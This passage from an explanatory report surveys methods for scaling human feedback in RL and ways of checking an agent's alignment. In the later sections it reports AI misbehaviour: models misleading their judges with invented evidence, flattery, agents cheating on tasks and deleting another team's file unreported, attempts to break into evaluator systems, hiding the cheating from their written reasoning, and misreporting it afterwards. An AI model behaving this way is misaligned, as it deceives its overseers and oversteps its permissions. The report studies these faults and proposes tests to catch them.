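Some algorithms can learn from old experience as well as new, but each stored step has the reward that an earlier reward model gave it. In the robot's memory, dropping the pills into the toy basket may still have a reward of 5, although the latest model would give it −2. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solved this by rescoring all stored experience whenever the reward model changed. It also had the agent explore before anyone judged it, rewarding it for reaching situations unlike those it had already stored. People could then start by comparing varied clips instead of random twitching.

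With up to 1,400 comparisons from a program that knew the true reward, three simulated robots learned to move as well as robots trained directly on that reward. Robots trained with Lee and colleagues' version of the 2017 preference method did not match their own counterparts trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. Lee and colleagues also gave comparisons themselves, and taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50. The 2017 researchers had used 900, but the two studies differed in several ways besides the rescoring. Another simulated robot had earned top scores on its hand-written reward by walking on one leg, but walked on both after 200 human comparisons.

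Rescoring adds no new human judgement, so a mistake in the latest reward model immediately affects the whole archive. If the model wrongly rewards putting pills in the basket, the policy starts learning to do this from every stored episode in which it happened. Rescoring with a corrected model fixes the stored rewards just as quickly, but the policy may have learned the mistake by then. Trainers should therefore test each new reward model on held-back labels before using it to rescore the archive.

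*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) also used the reward model to label pairs of clips that nobody had judged. The model trained on one of these labels only if it gave one clip at least a 99% chance of being preferred, or 99.9% for some tasks. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those thresholds require reward differences of about 4.6 and 6.9. *SURF* made extra examples from each human label by taking slightly different stretches of the two clips and assuming that the person's preference would stay the same.

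On a simulated window-opening task, SURF needed 400 comparisons to match training on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. In tests with a simulated walker, SURF's advantage was greatest with only 50 or 100 labels. Lowering the threshold to 95% made the results worse. Putting too many unjudged pairs in each training batch also made them worse, probably because the reward model began to overfit to those pairs.

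A reward model trained this way may become more confident in its existing predictions, including wrong ones. If the owner's early clips taught it that all paper is rubbish, it may label thousands of newspaper pairs with 99% confidence, and those labels will outweigh a few later corrections. Park and colleagues used a scripted teacher that never made mistakes, so their results don't show how far SURF would spread a careless human label. Cropping can also go wrong if it removes the moment that decided the person's choice, such as the mug hitting the floor at the end of the clip.

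### Imitating the person's ratings

Continuous ratings from a person provide enough examples to train a model that can take over the rating. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, asked 50 people with no experience of the tasks to guide game-playing agents for ten minutes per game. Each person hovered a mouse pointer over a scale, which gave the agent a rating at every step. The software allowed one or two seconds for reaction time and added the ratings to the game's own reward. Meanwhile, a second network learned to predict the person's rating from the agent's observation and action. After ten minutes the person stopped, and this network supplied the ratings for another ten minutes.

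In two maze games, one about finding treasure and the other about catching an opponent, agents trained with human ratings had a success rate up to 30% higher than agents trained with the same algorithm but no ratings. They could also reach the other agents' level in half the training time. In a simpler bowling game, the ratings made little difference. It is unclear how much the stand-in contributed, because Zhang and colleagues evaluated it only by looking at its predictions on new episodes.

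A network that stands in for a human trainer also copies that trainer's weaknesses. The 15 people who did best on a set of cognitive tests trained better agents than the group as a whole, and the network would imitate a poor trainer just as it would a good one. Because people's standards tend to rise as the agent improves, a network that learned from the first ten minutes of feedback could also keep giving positive feedback to play that was good only for a beginner, which matters more the longer it runs without the person.

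### Automating interventions

The classifier that took over blocking in the Atari experiments could stop dangerous actions, but robots often need someone to show them what to do instead. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced that person with rules based on a single demonstration. Their system, AutoSERL, works as follows:

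- If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the relevant part of the demonstrated path, the software guides it back, but never to a point it has already passed.
- If the gripper gets stuck near the object for 20 steps, the software moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.
- Once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten corrections, the software stops correcting it.

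AutoSERL succeeded in 50 out of 50 attempts on each of six tasks, including inserting a plug, hanging up a spoon and opening a drawer. Training took between 8 and 45 minutes. HIL-SERL, which had 20 demonstrations and a human supervisor, took at least as long on five of the six. On the spoon task, it needed 70 minutes of training, compared with 35 for AutoSERL. The robot also learned to insert the plug in 54 steps from a demonstration that took 99.

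Someone still had to mark each training attempt as a success or failure. The main tests also used the same starting arrangement every time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one demonstration is not enough to recover from failures that vary widely.

*UniIntervene++* illustrates this problem with a robot that had to move a ring. The gripper closed without picking up the ring, and AutoSERL's rules guided the empty gripper back to the demonstrated path. The robot then completed the remaining motions without the ring.

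The UniIntervene++ system learns which kind of help to give. A scheduler can leave control with the robot's policy, guide the arm back to a demonstrated path, or call a program built for the task, which can reopen the gripper and try again. Each use of help carries a small penalty. The system must also leave the robot to work unaided from time to time, and for longer as the robot improves, because the scheduler might otherwise keep helping when the robot no longer needs it.

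The table gives averages over five real tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. UniIntervene, the previous version, learned how to intervene before training began and did not change afterwards.

| Method | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

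The policy still needed help from software, which controlled the robot for about 55% of the steps. On the ring task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%. Part of the human effort had moved from supervision to preparation, such as building the task program. Without that program, success fell to zero on both tasks the researchers tried. The 0.8% does not include this preparation or the time someone spent standing by to stop the robot in an emergency.

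For values, the greater concern is that the scheduler learns when to help from the task reward. It steps in when the robot is failing at the task and leaves the robot alone when it succeeds, so a robot that efficiently recycles the owner's newspaper would appear to no longer need supervision. AutoSERL has a related weakness, because its rules would enforce any accidental habit in the single demonstration.

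### Sharing corrections across a fleet

If many robots share a policy, a correction to one of them can improve them all. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposed a measure called return on human effort, roughly the whole fleet's reward divided by the amount of human help it uses. If a hundred robots complete 500 tasks with ten hours of help, the return is 50 tasks per hour of help. If the corrections improve the shared policy enough that the same work needs only two hours of help the following week, the return rises to 250.

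In simulations with 100 robots, the researchers' rule for choosing which ones to help achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the rules they compared it with. It took account of safety violations, the policy's uncertainty and the risk of failure. All the rules allocated a limited group of supervisors, so the 8.8 figure does not measure the saving over having one supervisor per robot.

A shared policy spreads bad corrections as widely as good ones. An operator who teaches one robot to throw out old newspapers could cause a hundred households to lose theirs. It would be safer to share corrections about how to grip a newspaper but separately store each owner's wishes about what to do with it.

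### AI judges in place of people

A language model can judge far more behaviour than people can. RLTHF used one to label most of its data and left the doubtful cases to people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) divides the work similarly to train general-purpose reward models. People first verify a set of preferences under a strict protocol, and language models then use those preferences to guide their judgements of a much larger set. The developers repeatedly retrain the reward model and look for more examples of the kinds it gets wrong, so later labels go where they are most useful.

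An AI judge's accuracy matters less than the pattern of its mistakes. Suppose it labels a million pairs and gets 1% wrong. If the errors are scattered at random, correct labels on similar pairs will mostly cancel them out. But if newspapers make up 1% of the pairs and the judge gets all of them wrong, the reward model will be trained on 10,000 consistent labels in favour of recycling. Twenty corrections from the owner would have little effect unless the trainers gave them much more weight.

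Both judges would agree with the owner 99% of the time, so an overall agreement score can't distinguish them. Trainers need to compare human and AI labels separately for each kind of case, with extra checks wherever preferences are personal. They also need to repeat the comparison as the policy changes, because a fixed judge can become unreliable during training, as it did in the image-generation experiment.

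Each additional substitute for human feedback adds error. Suppose an AI judge agrees with people 95% of the time, a reward model agrees with that judge 95% of the time, and a smaller copy of the reward model agrees with the original 95% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the last model agrees with people only about 86% of the time. Liu and colleagues warn in their survey of self-improving agents that errors can also accumulate over rounds. Some labels in every round should therefore come directly from people.

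### Learning from ordinary use

An agent with many users can collect guidance without asking for it, as Composer and Meta's chat characters do. This guidance grows with use, so the share of the agent's experience that people judge doesn't have to shrink. But people reveal only what they happen to react to, and someone may accept an edit without noticing the fault in it.

Explicit corrections are more informative, but they are often lost when a session ends. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents and found that they kept having to repeat similar corrections. The researchers' system, VibeTrace, displays an agent's work as a diagram of its steps. The user can comment on a step, return to it and redirect the agent, or correct the final result.

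VibeTrace then turns the correction into a written "skill" that the agent can use in later tasks:

1. A language model estimates whether the correction is reusable, informative and safe to apply elsewhere.
2. The system describes when the lesson applies, what the agent should do differently and how. If a user made the agent read the existing code before changing it, the skill records that habit rather than the particular files.
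3. The system proposes adding a skill, revising or merging old ones, or removing one that is out of date.
4. A language model scores each proposal for quality and expected savings, and the system keeps at most three per task.

The agent stores what it learns as skills and its weights never change, so a person can read what it has learned and delete a bad skill. Yan and colleagues built up skills on 30 programming tasks and then tried them on 20 others, repeating the test five times. The agent used 23% fewer input tokens, and its tasks cost 15.5% less. Its pass rate rose from 65% to 68%, a difference of three successes in 100 attempts that could easily be chance. Skills based on the agent's own records, without feedback, left the pass rate at 65%.

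The feedback in this test came from stock messages that depended on whether the code passed its tests, so the experiment did not measure how well VibeTrace learns what people care about. Its scoring rule could even hinder such learning. A proposed skill scores zero unless it is expected to save all three of tokens, time and tool calls. If a user tells the agent always to ask before deleting a file, the extra question will probably use more of at least one of these each time. VibeTrace could then discard the instruction because it makes the agent slower, even though it is what the user wants. A system that learns from use should not reject a person's instructions because they reduce efficiency.

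### When more data helps

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Does RLHF Scale?* that extra data and computing power help RLHF less than they help pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. But their results depend on which data they added.

In one experiment, a policy practised on more than 200,000 requests while a fixed reward model scored its answers. The scores kept rising, but performance on separate mathematics and coding tests soon levelled off. The requests gave the policy more experience but no new human judgement. This is consistent with the limit Aouad and colleagues derived, in which practice eventually stops helping unless the number of human labels also grows.

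More labelled data for the reward model did help. Hou and colleagues varied the number of mathematics questions, up to 11,000, and the number of labelled solutions to each, from 5 to 40, then measured how well the reward model could pick a correct answer from several candidates. For the same amount of data, covering more questions worked better than adding solutions to the same ones, and the improvement was nearly linear in the number of questions. For the tidying robot, this suggests labelling a few clips from each of many rooms rather than many attempts in one room. However, the experiment tested only whether answers were correct, so the result may not apply to matters of taste.

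*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also found that more training data does not always improve the policy. Raising the share of newly collected data from 10% to 20% or 50% made overall performance noticeably worse. The paper suggests that good training requests are scarce, so a larger collection may contain more poor ones.

*WorldPM* (2025) studied preference data at a far larger scale, training reward models with up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million examples from public forums. The models got steadily better at detecting answers with deceptive features as data and model size increased. On questions with definite answers, only the larger models improved. More data did not consistently improve results on subjective preferences collected from a limited number of people or AI systems.

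That last result is the most important one for value alignment. Millions of strangers' preferences may help a reward model recognise a misleading answer, but it can't learn from them where one household keeps its mugs. Training on them first can still make the household's own labels go further. When the researchers started from the forum-trained models and then trained on smaller sets of 7,000 to 800,000 human preferences, the head start improved performance by more than 5% on many tests. The benefit for an owner with only 600 labels is unknown.

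The newer findings therefore do not really contradict the 2024 study. More training against the same reward model soon stops helping, while new labels continue to help, though each tenfold increase brings a slightly smaller gain than the last if the square-root-of-log formula holds. Online training needed a tenth as many labels because it asked about the current policy's answers and chose informative pairs. This suggests that trainers with few labels should first improve how they choose the answers people compare.

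### Why easy comparisons waste labels

Some comparisons are so uninformative that the number of labels needed can grow exponentially. Suppose the owner's reward is 0 for leaving a toy under the sofa, 5 for putting a mug on the counter and 8 for putting it on the shelf. The trainers want to know whether the shelf is better than the counter, but they ask the owner to compare each with an old clip of the toy under the sofa. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the counter clip should lose about once in 150 comparisons and the shelf clip about once in 3,000. The owner could answer a hundred questions about each without showing which they prefer. If the owner compares the shelf directly with the counter, the shelf should win 95% of the time, so a few answers will probably be enough to show the preference.

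Informative answers become about 2.7 times rarer for each extra point of reward that separates the new clips from the old one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that this is why earlier guarantees for RLHF with continuing feedback required a number of labels that grows exponentially with R, the range of possible rewards. The problem is worst when one response in each pair always comes from the starting policy, because the improved policy then wins almost every time, even if it is still far from the best possible policy.

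Their algorithm, SE-POPO, keeps replacing the opponent:

1. The starting policy becomes the first "sampler", which supplies one answer in each pair.
2. The policy in training supplies the other answer, and a judge chooses between them.
3. The policy trains on these choices, with a bonus that encourages it to try answers that might beat the sampler's.
4. After a set number of steps, the trained policy becomes the new sampler, and a fresh policy starts training against it.

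Even a weak opponent is useful for a while, because a policy that learns to beat it reliably earns a certain amount more reward than it does. Each replacement of the opponent repeats that gain, so about R replacements cover the whole reward range. After that, the comparisons are close enough to be informative.

The number of labels in the resulting guarantee grows with R⁷ instead of exponentially, but doubling the range still multiplies the bound by 128. Ignoring the other factors, R⁷ is smaller than e^R only when R is above about 21, so the theorem does not guarantee fewer labels when the range is small. It also assumes that the set of rewards the algorithm can learn includes the true one, and that preferences have a simple mathematical form.

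The measured gains were small. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model for three rounds, with a reward model as the judge. SE-POPO won 73.3% of comparisons on new requests of the same kind, while an ordinary method without the exploration bonus won 72.4%. SE-POPO's answers were also slightly longer. In a separate test, the win rate after three rounds was 91.2% when both answers came from the latest policy and 89.4% when one came from the original. In the latter case, the quality of the answers hardly changed between the second round and the third.

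A good opponent for the tidying robot is therefore a recent version of itself. Comparisons are probably most useful when the clips' rewards differ by about one to three, since the owner's answer is then neither close to random nor obvious in advance. The trainers don't know the true rewards, but they can use the owner's answers to roughly check the difference. If the newer clip wins nearly every comparison, they should replace the older version with a better one.

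## Checking the agent's alignment and recognising failure

An agent that wins comparisons with its older versions may have learned what people value, or only what makes them pick one clip over another. Trainers have to find out which after every round. The reward model's score is the easiest measure to get, but trainers can't use it to tell the difference, because the agent has trained to raise it.

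### How far the score can mislead

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect at OpenAI. A reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges and chose between pairs of answers from a language model. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these choices. They then trained policies against the smaller models and tracked how both the smaller models and the original one scored the policies' answers.

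The trained reward model's score kept rising. The judge's score, which stood for true approval, rose and then fell. It followed the formula

R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here R is the gain in true approval, measured in standard deviations, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, so it grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The researchers fitted α and β to the data. Roughly, α determines how fast approval rises at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, the curve looks like this:

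| KL divergence | d | True approval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.0 | 1.29 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 1.48 |
| 196 | 14.0 | 1.01 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0 |
| 625 | 25.0 | −1.09 |

The gain peaks where log d equals α/β − 1, which is 2 in this example. It falls to zero at a KL of 403, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training. Trainers who watched only the reward model's score would think the last policy in the table was the best.

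Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could train against them for longer. More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. That threshold applies only to this experiment, since simulated robots needed far fewer. Using four times as many labels brought an improvement that going over the same labels four times did not. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping early, and did not raise true approval at any given distance from that point.

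*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Overoptimised language models often write very long answers, but correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

The other extension concerns the number of labels, for which Gao and colleagues found no simple rule. The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived implies that ten times as many labels justify an increase in KL of about 2.3. Trainers can't use it to decide when to stop, though, because different training methods need very different amounts of KL for the same improvement, so they still have to compare saved versions.

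### The agent persuades its judges

People can approve of behaviour that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment left out such cases, and they mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Similarly, a tidying robot could learn to push toys behind the sofa, where the camera can't see them. The owner would prefer those clips, and a more accurate reward model would reproduce that mistake more closely.

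*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real judges. In one task, a language model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. The judges earned more for correct decisions, and nobody told them whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

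| Task and training reward | Judges' error rate | Share of wrong outputs that judges approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on careful ratings of similar answers | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Reading, reward model trained on public chatbot preferences | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

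Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. They spent at least as long on the later outputs, and the students wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain their errors.

The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. Their arguments were more consistent, and they invented more convincing evidence, such as economic statistics. Their incorrect programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One of these programs passed every test the student wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's incorrect program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

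When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models improved at the task and were much less likely to mislead people when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The researchers designed the programming reward to imitate how the students checked programs, without using human labels, and it agreed with a student's verdict almost as well as another student did. The models had only 7 billion parameters and wrote single answers, so the size of the effect could be quite different for a current agent. Judges with more time would presumably make fewer mistakes, but few projects can spend an hour on every label.

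The warning sign is a rise in approval that careful checking does not confirm. To test for it, experts can collect outputs they know are wrong and have ordinary judges rate them without telling the judges about the errors. If the judges approve more of the new version's mistakes than of the old version's, the agent has become more persuasive. Both sets of mistakes should come from tasks that both versions got wrong. Otherwise, a better agent could look more deceptive because it no longer makes obvious mistakes. About 60 wrong outputs from each version should be enough to detect a change as large as those in the reading task.

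Software may not be able to replace this test. One method looks for signs of falsehood in a model's internal activity. It had detected flawed programs almost perfectly when researchers deliberately trained a model to write them, but it did little better than chance on Wen's models.

### The agent flatters its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

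The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of the chatbot changes over time.

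Before release, the update had also scored well on standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured flattery. The company released the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when test results are good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgement.

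This is OpenAI's own early account, and it includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. But it shows why users' approval was such a weak check. If thumbs-up ratings help to train a model, a trial of whether users like the model partly measures the same thing again.

One sign of flattery is that people approve of the agent's work at the time and regret it later. The tidying robot's owner may enjoy a bare table in the evening but spend the next morning looking for a letter. Asking for a second rating after a day or a week would reveal this. A more direct test is to change only what the agent knows about the person's opinion. Trainers could give a purchasing agent the same 50 contracts twice, once with a note that the manager likes the supplier and once with a note that the manager has doubts. If the agent's verdict changes on 12 contracts, but on only two when it sees the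 same note both times, the agent is probably telling the manager what they want to hear.

### The agent forgets earlier lessons

A new round can undo earlier learning, as happened when the *Pong* agent gradually forgot to avoid the forbidden zone. An average score can hide this. If the tidying robot gets better at handling twelve kinds of object but starts putting pills in the toy basket again, its average score will probably still go up.

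Changing a neural network to fix one behaviour can alter others. Software developers guard against a similar problem with regression tests, which check that a change has not broken anything that used to work. In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) propose the same kind of check for reward models. Every correction would have to pass a search for new weaknesses and a set of tests based on known good behaviour, and a person would then have to approve it. Malomgré and Simoens have not tried this in an experiment, but their reason for proposing it is sound.

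Trainers can build such a collection by saving every situation in which people corrected a serious mistake. They should run each situation several times. If the robot now mishandles the pills in one attempt out of ten, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, while 29 runs have a 95% chance of catching it. A person also needs to review the failures, because an old test can mark correct new behaviour, such as keeping the low shelves clear for the cat, as a failure.

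### The agent behaves well only where people look

An agent that learns from people's approval isn't rewarded for doing well at things they never see. A language-model agent may therefore take a forbidden shortcut to finish a task and present the result as ordinary work. Recent measurements show that agents differ greatly in how often they do this.

The security company Gray Swan has tested 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using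 and finished without filing a report.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of cheating, a person reading random runs would need to read about four from Gemini 3.8 Flash, 36 from Gemini 4 Neon or more than 370 from GPT-6.2 Astra.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied agents that had to find a hidden code by breaking into simulated computer systems, within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system outside the task. One task was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. The agent kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

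These results are consistent with Gray Swan's low figures. In a hacking task, the forbidden actions closely resemble the permitted ones, so we should expect more cheating than in office work. AISI also found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that the details of training matter a lot.

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning, which helps a judge when it reveals a plan to cheat. Finding no such plan is only weak evidence that the agent isn't cheating. In AISI's tests, models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the action that broke the rules. Other models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. Asking models afterwards was no more reliable, because they did not consistently admit what they had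 done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts to examine how advances in AI could weaken current methods of oversight.

Records of the agent's actions are better evidence. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But none managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

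Someone has to review the agent's logs, usually with software doing most of the reading. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its software found, but it warns that the software may have missed others. People should therefore also check some of the logs that the software didn't flag.

Trainers can check whether an agent behaves differently when people are watching by comparing announced tests with similar tasks from ordinary use, judging both from the full records. Three violations in 300 announced tests and 15 in 300 ordinary tasks would be a clear warning. The two sets of tasks have to be equally difficult, because otherwise the agent may commit more violations in ordinary use only because those tasks are harder.

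### Can a few questions reveal an agent's values?

All these tests take time, and each looks for a particular fault. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for something closer to a driving test, with a small set of questions that every aligned agent passes and every misaligned one fails. They call an agent aligned to within ε if, in every situation s,

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε

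where V*(s) is the most reward, by the person's standards, that any policy could expect from that point on, and V(s) is what this agent's policy can expect. If ε is 0, no policy would serve the person better.

The questions ask the agent which of two outcomes it prefers, and a good question is one that aligned and misaligned agents answer differently. Suppose the tidying robot's owner gives 3 points for each mug on the shelf and takes away 10 for each breakage. The robot has learned to give 3 points for a mug but takes away only 2 for a breakage. Both prefer one mug on the shelf to none, so that question is useless. A better one is whether to shelve one mug safely or shelve four and break a glass:

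| Weights | One mug, no breakage | Four mugs, one breakage |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's | 3 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Robot's | 3 | 12 − 2 = 10 |

The robot gives the wrong answer and fails. A robot that passed would have shown that it ranks a breakage as worse than losing three mugs' worth of points, so there would be no need to ask about three mugs and one breakage. Dropping such redundant questions keeps the test short.

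In a small grid world with an island, two questions were enough to prove that a robot was aligned. One checked that it would rather reach the goal than keep wandering, and the other that it would rather cross dry land than water. In a driving simulator, a program with known preferences took the place of a person. The researchers reduced 100 of its answers to a six-question test that classified every agent correctly. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, the method was 72% accurate.

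Brown and colleagues prove that two questions can cover infinitely many environments that share the same situations and rewards. But each question is an environment that the tester has designed for the purpose, and the tester must be able to see everything the robot would do in it.

The guarantees need several assumptions that real agents rarely meet. The agent has to act perfectly according to some reward of its own, whereas trained policies are inconsistent and make mistakes. The person and the agent also have to describe the world using the same features. If the robot can't tell a half-read newspaper from an old one, no question about newspapers will reveal what the owner needs to know. (Brown and colleagues suggest that an approximate match may still be useful.)

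The agent's answers must also match its behaviour. Language models may not meet this condition, since AISI found that they can give the approved answer and then do something else. Watching the agent act avoids that problem but no longer provides the guarantee, because the agent could act differently the next time it is in the same situation.

A fixed test also loses its value if the questions get into the training data, which is why Gray Swan keeps its test items private. A short test is therefore most useful for rejecting agents. The robot that would break a glass to shelve three more mugs needs more training, however well it does elsewhere. Trainers could also test the reward model on the questions before training a policy against it, when a mistake is still easy to fix.

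### An acceptance test

The following test combines these checks. No study has included the whole test, and the numbers are only a starting point. Suppose the company with a hundred tidying robots has finished a round and must decide whether to install the new version. Before seeing any results, it writes down what would stop the release.

1. **Use fresh judges.** The judges should not have supplied any of the training labels, and should not know which version they are watching. Some should judge quickly, as the original labellers did. Others should have plenty of time and the robot's full record, including what happened out of the camera's view. For personal matters, such as where the mugs go, they need the household's wishes in writing. The owners should judge as well, but McKinlay and colleagues note that agents can influence people's values, so someone who has lived with a robot for months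 may have grown used to habits that a newcomer would object to.

2. **Test unseen situations.** These should include homes that played no part in training, the collection of past corrections, and a few jobs that the robot can't complete honestly. With more toys than the basket can hold, a good robot will leave some out and report it, while a bad one may hide them. AISI discovered its most striking case of cheating by accident, on a task that was impossible to solve.

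3. **Compare the new version with the previous one.** The judges watch both versions do the same job and pick the better one, for 200 jobs. If the versions are equally good, the new one has less than a 3% chance of winning 114 or more. If people would really prefer it 60% of the time, it has about an 83% chance of reaching that number. The company also checks whether quick judges approve more of the new version's known mistakes than of the old version's.

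4. **Audit at random.** The company installs the new version in a few homes that have agreed to take part, and people review a random sample of ordinary working days, large enough to rule out the rarest fault that matters.

5. **Follow the rule for rolling back.** The company restores the previous version if the audit finds a serious violation, if the robot has forgotten an important lesson, or if the careful judges do not prefer the new version. An experienced tester who feels that something is wrong should be able to pause the release while others investigate. The next attempt should not start from the rejected version.

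Suppose the new version wins 131 of the 200 comparisons with quick judges but only 97 with careful ones. The company should reject it, because the robot has probably learned to make its work look better than it is. Averaging the two results would give 57%, just enough to pass, and would hide the gap between quick and careful judges.

Making 200 quick comparisons at 20 seconds each takes a little over an hour, while 200 careful ones at five minutes each take about 17 hours. A single household can't do that after every update, so it would have to rely on the company's test and check only its own preferences.

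### Whether more rounds cure these faults

There is a good case that they do. Gao's formula implies that splitting the same amount of training into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, raises true approval by

β × d × log k

In the example above, approval had fallen back to zero when d reached 20.1. With two rounds instead of one, approval at that distance would be about 2.8. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once rounds become very short. Wolf's experiment later supported the general idea that more rounds help, since overoptimisation shrank over four rounds. Asking for feedback again can also correct faults that nobody foresaw, such as the endless *Pong* rallies.

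The opposing view is that each round closes one loophole and the agent finds another, as it did in *Road Runner*. Wolf and colleagues say repeated training may only postpone the exploitation of the reward model or set off a recurring cycle. Their results are mixed. The average scores of the reward model and the simulated judge moved closer together, but averages can hide disagreements. When the researchers compared the full spread of scores, they found that the mismatch grew again late in every round, though fastest in the first. AISI makes a similar point about cheating, which developers have known about for more than a year and have not eliminated.

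The two sides are partly talking about different errors. A new round of feedback corrects the reward model where it disagrees with the judges, but it doesn't correct the judges' own mistakes, which Gao's formula leaves out. If Wen's judges had given more labels under the same time limit, the next reward model would have learned to reward the same convincing wrong answers, probably with more confidence.

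When an agent fails the acceptance test, the trainers should find out whether the labellers could have seen the fault. If the robot handles pills badly in view of the camera, another round of feedback on clips of its current behaviour will probably help. If it hides toys behind the sofa, more clips from the same camera will only strengthen the habit, so the trainers need to move the camera before collecting more labels.
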